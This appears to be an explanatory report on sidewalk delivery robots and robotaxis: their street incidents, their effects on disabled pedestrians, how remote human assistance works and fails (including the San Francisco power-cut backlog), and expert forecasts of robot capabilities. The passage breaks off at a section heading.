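In Seoul, people nearly always gave way, and the robots rarely moved aside for anyone. When a person was in front, a robot sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to pass. It did neither for banners, boxes, dogs or other robots. The horn gets the food there sooner, but it leaves the pedestrian to avoid a collision.

Delivery robots in Seoul had more human help than a customer would have guessed. In the busier district, one employee moved each meal from an indoor robot to an outdoor one, and another watched the robots from a distance. Cheon and Shin saw an operator slip into a shop to avoid being noticed by a customer collecting an order. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) cites other research on this kind of hidden work, including maintenance and supervision.

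These studies are useful for finding events that logs miss, but each covers only a few days in a place with unusually many robots. The researchers on the pavement also couldn't see what the remote workers were doing, so a remote worker may have been controlling the robot during a crossing the researchers recorded as smooth.

### Two bus shelters in three days

A single well-documented crash can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. The two best examples are from Chicago in March 2026.

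At about 4 p.m. on Sunday 22 March, a Serve robot named Nasir was passing a bus shelter in the West Town neighbourhood. According to Popular Science's description of the videos, it was almost halfway past when it suddenly turned and drove through a glass panel. It sat still for a few moments, covered in broken glass, then backed up several feet and later drove away, dropping pieces of glass on the pavement.

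At about 8.30 on the Tuesday morning, a Coco robot crashed through the glass of another bus shelter, in Old Town. Nobody was hurt in either crash, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Both shelters had new glass by Wednesday morning, at the companies' expense.

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told the reporter whose article appears on GRASP Lab's site that the robot has three sensors so that if one misses something, the others can detect it. That day, all three missed the glass. If each sensor missed one pane in 100 and the misses were unrelated, all three would miss only one pane in a million. But if one pane in 1,000 is so clean, in such dull light, that no sensor can detect it, the robot will miss at least one in 1,000, however good the sensors are otherwise. Kashani called the failure unusual, and it may be, but the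 robot's video showed that the glass was hard to see, so the three misses probably had a common cause.

Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, said the company's robot crashed after a remote operator decided to get round one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. He said dull weather had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, but insisted it was "not a sensor malfunction". The operator was relying on the robot's pictures, however, so the poor light impaired both the robot and its human backup.

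The failure here had more to do with not knowing what a bus shelter is than with poor eyesight. People sometimes walk into clean glass too, but a courier standing there would have seen the frame and posts and expected a wall between them. The operator presumably knew to expect one as well, but had to apply that knowledge to a picture on a screen.

Both companies added rules to fix the problem. Serve's robots now slow down near bus shelters, and Coco has told its operators never to drive through one. These rules should prevent most repeats, but they may not help with a glass door left half open across the pavement.

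Almost everything known about the causes comes from the two companies. Coco had announced a new positioning system less than two weeks before its crash, but told Popular Science that the cause was unrelated to how the robot works out its location. No independent investigator has confirmed that explanation. Coco also said this was the first such collision in more than a million miles. From one crash in a million miles, the true rate could be as high as one in about 210,000 miles (the 95 per cent upper bound), and higher in a city with many glass shelters.

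### Collisions with people

The most serious injury among these reports happened in Jersey City in October 2025. A man cycling in a bike lane suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone when he and an Avride robot making deliveries for Uber Eats collided. According to NJDOT BPRC (2026), a centre for walking and cycling under New Jersey's transport department, the robot appeared to start leaving immediately, but a bystander stopped it.

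It is unclear from the account whether the robot or the cyclist failed to give way, and therefore whether the robot should have looked behind it before entering the lane. A human courier who had collided with a cyclist would normally realise that the cyclist was hurt, stay with him and call an ambulance. The robot did not wait, either because it did not register the accident or because its software had no instruction to wait, and no remote worker stopped it in time.

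Even a minor collision with a delivery robot can leave the injured person with nobody to talk to, whereas a human courier could apologise and give a name. In May 2026, an Avride robot bumped into a woman in central Philadelphia, and she had a frustrating time trying to report it, according to PhillyVoice (2026).

A company and an injured person can give very different accounts of the same accident. In autumn 2025, a 33-year-old man in Chicago tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus. He said he needed stitches and a tetanus injection. A Serve representative said he had "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim for him. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports both accounts. The man may have walked away before the pain or bleeding became obvious, in which case the robot's video would have shown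 what looked like a harmless stumble.

### Other failures on the street

In February 2026, a Coco robot in East Hollywood snagged a piece of metal fencing and dragged it through a residential area. A person would have felt the tug and heard the scraping. According to Failure First, a blog about robot failures, the robot did not detect that it was pulling anything, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

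On Monday 31 August 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking the pavement. Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots change route at the same moment as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). People leaving a crowded building resolve this problem by letting each other go first, but the robots either had no equivalent or it did not work. The incident also shows, on a small scale, how one fault can affect many robots at once.

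Delivery robots could do much more harm in emergencies, but the evidence is thin. The Business Times reports that they have blocked ambulances, collided with trains and entered an active fire zone, but it gives no place or date for any of these incidents, so the claims still need to be checked. A person can hear a siren, work out where the ambulance is heading and get out of its way, whereas a robot that stops when confused may block it.

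### People who cannot step aside

In the field studies, nearly every encounter that went smoothly depended on a person moving out of the robot's way. This is harder for people who use wheelchairs, cannot see the robot or are unsteady on their feet.

In September 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood stopped in front of a person using a mobility device. Failure First says that she could not get round it because the pavement was too narrow and the kerb too high, and that a video of the incident had more than 20 million views. A CBS headline from the same month, listed by NJDOT BPRC, describes a man with cerebral palsy and a collision. The two reports probably refer to the same event, so the details are uncertain.

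The blog's measurements show how such a standoff can happen. A standard American pavement is five feet wide, a motorised wheelchair needs about three feet and a Serve robot is about two feet wide, so together they take up the whole width. A courier would back up to a driveway or briefly step into the road. A robot could back up too, but it would have to recognise that the other person had no way past.

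Even a short blockage can be serious. At public meetings in Pittsburgh, members of a disability task force complained about a rule that gave companies up to an hour to move a rental scooter blocking the pavement. Weinberg and colleagues apply the same objection to robots. They note that a robot in an earlier Pittsburgh pilot blocked a dropped kerb, which a wheelchair user needs to get off the road.

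Not all disabled people object to the robots. A wheelchair user who met one on a Pittsburgh crossing liked its face and rated its safety five out of five because it stopped and waited for her to move. But she was one of very few disabled people the researchers saw, and they did no separate study with disabled residents.

*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reports that delivery robots struggle with many of the same pavements as people with mobility disabilities. Both would benefit from smoother surfaces and more ramps. Coco says it already shares pavement data with an app that helps visually impaired people avoid obstacles. Hoboken, New Jersey, hired robots in summer 2026 to record its kerbs and pavements. The needs of robots and disabled people can also conflict. In Seoul, the raised paving that guides blind people noticeably affected how well the robots moved.

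### Robots that cannot get up

A person who trips usually gets up again, but a wheeled delivery robot on its side has to wait for a passer-by or a member of staff to lift it, so one push can take it out of service.

Dobrosovestnova saw no bullying in Tallinn beyond people standing in front of a robot or nudging it to see what it would do. Pittsburgh's pilot that same year recorded seven people kicking robots and three who flipped one or threw it into a skip. Chicago's records for 2025 include a Coco robot pulled from a canal in July and three Serve robots flipped in December, one of them during a delivery.

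The 2026 attacks in the United States got more attention. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement, and the video drew nearly 2.5 million views. In Miami, a man tried to throw one off a bridge. Kashani says Serve gave its robots eyes and names partly to discourage vandalism. The robot that Jag Gonzalez set upright in Los Angeles had these features, but three hours later he found a man kicking it on another corner.

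Nobody knows how common this is. Kashani says his company very rarely calls the police, and a Philadelphia police spokesperson said that officers know only about the cases people report. Videos make it seem more common than it is, because people rarely post footage of a robot that arrives undisturbed. Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist at La Salle University in Philadelphia, asked students what it would take for them to kick a delivery robot. One in five said they would consider aggression for $100, but the offer was hypothetical, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do.

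Avride told the New York Post that when someone approaches or interferes, its robots in most cases "simply stop and wait". That is a sensible way to avoid hurting anyone, but it lets anybody stop a delivery without force by standing in the robot's way. Carolyn Marvin, a retired professor, disrupted robots in Philadelphia for months to protest the loss of couriers' jobs before police arrested her in October 2026 for blocking one.

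Most people who delay robots mean no harm. In Pittsburgh, a mother and four children gathered around one for more than a minute to look at it, and it stayed where it was.

Frequent short stops in a crowd can nearly double the time a delivery takes. If a 2.2-kilometre trip takes a robot 22 minutes on an empty pavement, having to stop for ten seconds every 100 metres would add less than four minutes. Stopping every 20 metres would mean 110 stops and a trip of about 40 minutes. In Seoul, the robots stopped often during the lunch hour and ran smoothly at quieter times. Construction workers watching one on a hot afternoon joked that the food would spoil. A human courier rarely has to stop completely in a crowd, because they can guess who is about to move and say "excuse me".

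### Chicago's pilot and its critics

Chicago has the fullest public record of delivery robots in an American city. Its council approved a pilot in 2022. Coco started in two wards in late 2024, and Serve brought in 50 robots in September 2025. By May 2026, the two companies had about 100 robots there. The city's business and transport departments run the pilot, which ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it.

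In December 2025, the city added a category for delivery robots to 311, its line for complaints and other non-emergency requests. The category makes it easier to report a blocked pavement, but the number of complaints also depends on how many people know about the line and how annoyed they are.

Daniel La Spata, the 1st Ward's council member, said residents who answered his survey overwhelmingly opposed bringing in more robots. He temporarily barred both companies from the ward, according to Popular Science. Josh Robertson, a father on the city's North Side, started a petition to pause the pilot until a public hearing, and more than 3,600 people signed it. After the shelter crashes, Robertson said he was thankful that no child had been on the other side of the glass.

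The survey and the petition show substantial, organised opposition, but not what share of Chicagoans oppose the robots, because people who dislike them have more reason to respond or sign than people who barely notice them. Bayard Elfvin, whose security camera filmed the West Town crash, said the robots didn't really bother him, though he thought they had "some issues to work out". Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was serving its purpose by showing what needed to improve.

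Opinions of the robots may also depend on the time of day. Office workers in Seoul called the robots a nuisance on their way to lunch and patted them on the way back. People who worked on the street all day mostly ignored the robots. Some restaurant staff preferred robots to delivery riders because the staff were tired of dealing with people.

Public acceptance of the robots doesn't show that they are useful. After a trial, San José's transport department told Cities Today that it had not found "an obvious use case" that benefited residents or local businesses. That trial involved earlier robots, and a company with thousands of paying customers could fairly reply that those customers have found a use.

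### Incidents per mile

An authority would need to record both incidents and distance driven to compare robots with couriers, or this year's robots with last year's. Chicago comes closest to doing this. For 2025, Coco and Serve reported what The Spokesman-Review calls "just a handful" of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement.

If "a handful" means five, there was one incident per 6,000 miles. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 2,600 miles to one in 18,500. At Starship's average distance per delivery, one incident per 6,000 miles is about one per 4,400 deliveries. A fleet making 7,000 deliveries a day would then have about three incidents every two days.

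The figure is rough for other reasons too. The companies report the incidents themselves, and the count combines incidents of very different severity, such as an injured man and a robot in a canal. It leaves out unreported incidents, such as a wheelchair user having to turn back. There is no comparable figure for couriers on bicycles or in cars, who also injure people. Kashani argues that robots make the city safer because each robot trip replaces a car trip, but some of those trips would have been on foot or by bicycle.

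Pittsburgh's pilot gives a second rough estimate of the collision rate, for older robots. It recorded two collisions in about 1,400 deliveries, one with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. That is one in 700, though the true rate could be between one in 200 and one in 6,000, and some of the driving was for mapping. Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions in their 25 hours of observation, but a period that short can easily include none.

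Even rough figures like these are hard to find elsewhere. NJDOT BPRC says that no uniform policies govern the robots and that inconsistent incident reporting is one of the gaps. According to Failure First, the state laws that allow delivery robots typically don't require companies to report incidents. No American authority appears to publish regular figures for pavement robots that combine incidents with distance travelled.

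Better records would still take time to become useful. Suppose the incident rate of Chicago's robots halved, from one incident per 6,000 miles to one per 12,000. To have a good chance of detecting the change, the city would need records from about 275,000 miles of driving before the change and another 275,000 after. If each of the city's 100 robots drove ten miles a day, it would take about nine months to cover each distance.

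## How remote help works and where it fails

A passer-by can lift a robot out of a rut, but delivery companies rely on remote workers for most other problems. The cost of this help depends largely on how many robots each worker can look after. Delivery companies publish little about how these workers do their jobs. Makers of driverless cars and trucks have said more, because seven companies, including the trucking company Aurora (2026), had to answer questions from US Senator Edward Markey.

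### One request for help

Motional's letter describes how one of its driverless taxis gets remote help. The car comes across something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, and stops. It sends a worker in Las Vegas its view of the scene and a proposed plan. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again, in case the street has changed, and stays put if something is in the way. If remote advice can't solve the problem, the company may send someone.

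Requests for help often wait in a queue before a worker answers them. At Tesla, software assigns each request to a worker, who cannot connect to a car at will. Waymo matches the car with a free worker who has passed a test for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, while others require the worker to draw a path round an obstacle. Afterwards the worker returns to a pool to wait for another car.

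Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a worker answers, so a count of requests would overstate how much the cars depend on people. Markey also asked what share of requests changed the car's driving plan, a figure that would avoid this problem, but Waymo withheld that too.

Most of the seven companies say their workers can only advise. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort, where a worker can take over once the car is nearly stationary and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but says nobody has used it outside training. Remote driving can free a vehicle without waiting for field staff, but it depends much more on a fast connection than advising does.

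### How long an answer takes

Signals take time to travel between the vehicle and the worker. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, gives these one-way delays in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, workers in the United States | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, workers in the Philippines | 250 | Not given |
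| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 to the worker, 80 back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 30 miles per hour travels four metres, while a pavement delivery robot at 4 miles per hour travels about half a metre. The delay is therefore less dangerous with a delivery robot, although half a metre is enough to put a wheel over a kerb.

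Markey's staff found no research on how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous. They worry that delayed images could lead to bad advice in an emergency. The companies reply that the vehicle avoids collisions by itself and that remote staff advise only on what it should do next. The companies have the better argument for a vehicle that has already stopped, because a quarter-second delay matters little when the whole exchange takes what Waymo calls "a matter of seconds".

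The remote worker probably spends most of those seconds understanding the scene. A courier who has just walked up the street knows that the van ahead has been unloading for a while, but a remote worker joins in the middle and has to work out whether it is about to move. The worker may also have been looking at a street in another city a moment earlier.

Tiredness makes this harder, and companies manage it differently. May Mobility gives its workers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's workers have 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its workers give wrong answers.

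According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. All seven companies had said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can easily reject a blocked path, but the way past the bus may have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would not have caught the mistake. The worker's judgement was no better than the machine's, as with the Coco operator who chose a route through a bus shelter.

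### How many robots one worker can serve

*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can look after at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a simple formula for it. They call the time a robot can work acceptably without attention its *neglect time*. If N is the neglect time and I is the time a worker spends on each intervention, then

fan-out = (N + I) / I = N / I + 1

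If a delivery robot runs for 20 minutes between requests for help and each answer takes one minute, the fan-out, or number of robots one worker can handle, is 20 / 1 + 1 = 21. While the worker helps one robot, the other 20 keep driving, and the first needs help again when the worker has finished with the last. With remote driving, the neglect time, or how long a robot can run without help, is close to zero, so the fan-out is about one.

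The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the robots take turns and that the worker never rests or has to search for the right screen. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interventions take longer as the number of robots grows, because the worker has to remember more about each one and human working memory is small. If this raised the time per answer from one minute to two, the fan-out would fall from 21 to 11.

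A company can also easily raise a robot's neglect time without improving the robot. A robot that drives at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so it can go longer without attention, but it also makes fewer deliveries. Neglect time also depends on the place. The same robot may run unattended for an hour on a quiet campus path and for five minutes on a busy shopping street, so a company's fan-out in one district is a poor guide to its fan-out in another.

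Measuring the time per intervention is hard because much of the work is thinking, and an observer can't tell whether a worker staring at a screen is studying a robot's problem or daydreaming. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, avoid this by measuring the fan-out and how long robots stay active, then using the equation to calculate the effort. One way to measure fan-out is to give someone more robots than they can manage and count how many are working at any moment.

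Coco wants each operator to oversee ten or more robots, according to the summary of Asplund's interview. By the formula, an operator who spends half the time helping ten robots can give each one three minutes of help an hour, or a little over a minute per 22-minute trip. Coco could therefore reach its target even if every delivery needed about a minute of human help.

### When robots have to wait

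Robots don't take turns, so two will sometimes need help at the same moment and one will have to wait. The simplest model of this is called M/M/1. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that most answers are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that one worker takes the requests in order. If the worker is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before help begins is

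wait = I × ρ / (1 − ρ)

If each robot asks for help every 20 minutes and each answer takes one minute on average, ten robots keep the worker busy half the time, and the average wait is one minute. Eighteen robots keep the worker busy 90 per cent of the time, and the average wait is nine minutes. With 20 robots, the worker has no spare time, and in the model the queue keeps growing.

M/M/1 also assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. This is wrong for a small fleet, because a robot waiting for help does not make another request. The machine-repair model, which engineers developed for mechanics looking after factory machines, corrects this. In the table, each robot runs for an average of 20 minutes after receiving help before it stops again.

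| Robots | Worker busy, M/M/1 | Average wait, M/M/1 | Worker busy, corrected | Average wait, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 minute | 46% | 0.6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 3 minutes | 67% | 1.4 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 minutes | 78% | 2.1 minutes |
| 21 | Over 100% | No limit | 87% | 3.2 minutes |

With 18 robots, the average wait is therefore closer to two minutes than nine. One such wait on a 22-minute trip would not spoil a meal, but the robot could block a narrow pavement or stand in a road while it waits. Some robots would wait much longer than the average.

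Large companies can shorten waits by sharing workers. If ten workers answer requests from 180 robots through a single queue, there are still 18 robots per worker, and each worker is still busy 90 per cent of the time under the M/M/1 assumptions. But the average wait falls from nine minutes to about 40 seconds, because a robot waits only if all ten workers are busy. This is a good reason for Waymo to use a pool instead of giving each worker a fixed set of cars.

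A pool of workers is much less useful when something stops all the robots at once. If 18 robots stop together and one worker needs a minute for each, the last robot waits 17 minutes. The longest wait is about the same when 180 robots stop together and share ten workers. The waiting times in the table apply only when robots request help independently, and a snowstorm, a software fault or a power cut makes the requests arrive together.

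### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets.

The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes sent a worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

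*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's submission to a state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per car. Some news reports wrongly described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on without anybody having to fetch it.

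The number of dark junctions doesn't fully explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. If all 7,000 crossings had happened in the three and a half hours before Waymo suspended service at 5.55 p.m., that would be about 33 a minute. Even if each had needed a full minute of a worker's time, about 33 workers could have kept up on average. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later, although they also served other cities. The requests must therefore have come in bursts, or the answers must have taken much longer than usual. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which may have slowed the answers.

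Emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the phone. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and a third was in the way at the substation. The city recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved stalled cars, but Waymo told the regulator it knew of two.

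The order in which workers helped the cars may have mattered too. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, notes that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. A system that treats each car separately could send the rear car forward while the one in front still can't move, so somebody has to see the whole street and free the cars in the right order.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is fair, but the software produced the requests that overwhelmed the workers. Waymo's main fix is also to the software. Its cars now receive information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent a repeat, but an earthquake or a flood would create situations that the new software may not handle.

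Pavement robots could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Starship's robots cross about 20 roads on a 22-minute trip, so a robot that asked for confirmation at every crossing would need help about once every 1.1 minutes. If each answer took a minute, the fan-out would fall from 21 to about 2, and a fleet with one worker for every 18 robots would almost stop. This would do less harm than in San Francisco, because a robot waiting on the pavement doesn't block an ambulance. But customers would get cold food, and wheelchair users might find robots at many dropped kerbs.

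### Waymo's remote workers

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). About half work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. A senior team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. Keeping 70 assistants on duty every hour of the week requires several times that many people.

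These figures put an upper limit on how much remote help the cars get. Seventy people on duty day and night work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 trips a week, so a trip can use at most 1.8 minutes of a remote assistant's time on average. The true figure must be lower, because assistants need some idle time between requests to keep cars from waiting long for help.

This is strong evidence that nobody is secretly driving the cars, but much weaker evidence that the cars rarely ask for help. If a typical answer takes ten seconds, the workers could answer about ten questions on every trip. The average also doesn't show how many cars are on the road for each worker at the busiest hour. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, reports that Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to give its ratio of workers to operating cars.

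The workers' location has caused as much argument as their number. Workers in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, which Markey's office considers a safety risk because these workers have not had to pass an American test. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to its American staff. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said the workers' location had made no difference during the power cut. The typical delay to the Philippines is only a tenth of a second longer than within the United States, far too little to explain stops of more than two minutes.

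### When advice is not enough

A Waymo taxi can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, and remote workers can't close it, so the company has begun paying people nearby to do it. Euronews (2026) reports that Waymo and DoorDash confirmed a trial of these payments in Atlanta. One courier was offered $6.25 to go to the car and another $5 to close the door, according to Fortune (2026). In Los Angeles, drivers on the towing app Honk have reported getting up to $24.

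Closing a Waymo car's door takes seconds, so most of the payment covers the worker's trip to the car. These workers have to be near the vehicles, as a delivery company's field staff do. Waymo expects future cars to close their own doors. Designing a delivery robot that can recover after tipping over is harder, because it would need a way to push itself upright.

After the power cut, Waymo's own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to a spokesperson in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is about 4 per cent of the stops, but each retrieval probably took far longer than a remote answer. If a remote answer takes ten seconds and a retrieval takes an hour, the 62 retrievals would take as much work as 22,000 remote answers. Companies may save more labour by preventing a few retrievals than by eliminating the need for thousands of remote answers.

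Home robots have so far relied on a much more labour-intensive kind of help. When 1X opened orders for its Neo humanoid in October 2025, for $20,000 or $499 a month, it offered sessions in which an employee would steer the robot through chores it could not do alone. This is remote driving, so each employee can help only one robot at a time. If the employee were paid $20 an hour, ten hours of steering a month would cost $200 of the $499 monthly fee.

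Remote help is easier to schedule for home robots than for delivery robots because most chores can wait. If owners book sessions in advance, the company can spread the work evenly and avoid queues, whereas a delivery robot carrying hot food needs help within minutes. But a person steering a home robot remotely sees inside the home, which many customers would mind more than a stranger seeing their street.

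### What the law requires

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Each company decides how many workers it needs, where they work and how much delay is acceptable. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Markey's campaign to change this. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, also thinks the power cut showed a need for regulation.

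Under 2023 guidance from a consortium of vehicle companies, a remote assistant may give information or advice but may not drive. Waymo paid for an outside audit against this guidance in 2025 and passed. The audit covered training and daily operations, and included a visit of several days to one of the centres. But a company with well-trained workers can still have too few on duty in an emergency, and the audit did not prevent the backlog that December.

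California goes further than the federal government. Its vehicle regulator sets training requirements for remote workers, and a state law required companies to have a telephone line by July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. In the power cut, one dispatcher's call had lasted 53 minutes. The rule is useful because the city can check compliance by timing calls, but it doesn't cover requests for help from the cars. A company could comply by hiring more people to answer the telephone without reducing how long its cars wait.

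San Francisco has also asked for rules that cover the cars, requiring companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, rehearse them with the city, and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. Waymo has claimed that much of that information is confidential. The city's case is strong, because the stops happen on public roads and it can't plan ambulance routes around them without knowing where they tend to occur.

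Separate state laws and city permits govern delivery robots. Washington State, for example, allows them only if a person is controlling or monitoring them. This prevents companies from leaving robots entirely unattended, but "monitoring" is as vague in the law as in the companies' own statements. A limit on how long a robot may wait for help would be easier to enforce and would let companies choose how to meet it.

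### A cost that shrinks or a job that stays

Many engineers regard remote help as temporary. Each answer from a worker can be used to train the software, so the robots should gradually stop needing help with the same situations. Waymo says its cars now make significantly fewer requests per mile, and it expects this trend to continue. Some companies are also handing part of the work to AI models, such as the one that checks scenes for Avride.

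Motional's figures seem to support this view, but they show only that its cars learned to handle one type of problem, not that they need less help overall. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. If other requests stayed at the same level, requests about obstacles fell by more than 99 per cent, which would be remarkable. If the total number of requests stayed the same, other requests rose more than ninefold. Motional did not give the totals needed to work out how much either type of request changed.

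Cost is another reason to expect some remote workers to stay. At $20 an hour, a worker who steers a single robot costs $20 per robot-hour. With ten robots per worker, the cost falls to $2, and with 100 it falls to 20 cents. Removing the worker at that point would save only those 20 cents per robot-hour, and the company would have no one to deal with unexpected problems. Olsen and Goodrich called robots that need no human at all "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal", and thought it more useful to get more out of a small amount of human attention.

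Better robots could make emergencies worse if companies respond by employing fewer remote workers. Suppose a company has 180 robots and ten remote workers, and a power cut stops every robot. If each robot needs a minute of help, the workers can restart them all in 18 minutes. A few years later, the robots ask for help a tenth as often, so the company keeps only one worker. On an ordinary day the service runs just as well, and each delivery costs less. But if another power cut stops all 180 robots, the worker will need three hours to restart them.

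The company can prevent this by making its robots handle power cuts on their own, as Waymo is trying to do, but it would have to anticipate each kind of emergency. Otherwise it has to either pay for workers who are idle most of the time or put fewer robots on the street when the workers can't keep up. Zoox, a robotaxi company, already monitors how busy its remote workers are and takes cars out of service if necessary.

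## What experts forecast, and how earlier forecasts turned out

How long delivery companies will need remote workers depends partly on how quickly robots improve. Experts have been forecasting the pace of this progress for years, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### When AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The questions barely changed over the first three rounds, according to the group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare the answers.

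*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round of the survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. It covered 39 tasks, four of them physical, with about 250 estimates for each task.

| Task | What the robot has to do | When researchers gave it an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | Within ten years |
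| LEGO | Assemble any set from its instructions, using non-specialised hardware | Within ten years, but after laundry |
| Race | Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Within ten years, but after LEGO |
| House wiring | Install the wiring in a new home from a one-sentence description | More than ten years away |

Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 per cent.

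A task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", so the laundry forecast could come true without anyone building or selling the robot. But the robot has to be as fast as a shop employee, who probably needs well under a minute per shirt. Dyna's robots fold about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. The forecast runs until 2033, so it is not yet late.

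The answers depended heavily on the wording. Half the respondents estimated the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing a task, and the other half estimated the chance by a given year. When the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The second wording generally produced later dates, so a different mix of wordings could have moved the laundry forecast by years.

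Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the average wait for the race fell by about 3.5 years among people who named a year. For laundry it fell by only 0.7 years, less than the 15 months that had passed, so the expected date hardly moved. The laundry estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.4 years longer to 4.7 years shorter. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, but respondents apparently did not expect better language models to help much with folding. They may have been wrong, because developers now usually build robot foundation models on models that learned from text and pictures. Grace and colleagues drew their sample from six journals and conferences, none of which specialises in robotics.

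AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before Holson set his chores. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The 1,580 respondents expected an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years sooner than in the 2023 round. The date for every *occupation* was 2098.

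These two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because if machines could do every task, it is unclear which jobs would be left for people for another 56 years. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds and could not explain it. People may picture a whole working day, with its interruptions and physical work, when they read "occupation", but think of something a computer could do when they read "task". Whatever the reason, these dates are too unstable to use for planning.

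### Running came before folding

The 2023 respondents expected laundry to become feasible before the race, and that order now looks wrong. Understanding AI reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, about 0.7 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's world record. A year earlier, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds.

The sprinting robot averaged about 11 metres per second. The best human runners run 5 kilometres in a little under 13 minutes, or about 6.5 metres per second. TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons, but multitasking a long way* (2026) reports that humanoids can already run marathons. A well-funded laboratory could therefore probably build a robot to win the 5-kilometre race within a year, which is all the survey's definition requires.

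Fast running is weak evidence that a robot can do chores. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, according to Hindustan Times. A robot can practise a movement many thousands of times in simulation, and a cleared track closely matches the simulated ground. The robot then performs its routine like a blindfolded gymnast, and if an unexpected kerb or a small child is in the way, it cannot adapt and falls over. Kitchens and pavements are full of things that differ from what the robot practised with.

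Most of these athletic robots are not doing practical work. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that over 60 per cent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or companies gathering training data, according to Hindustan Times.

### Forecasts that were too slow, and others that were too fast

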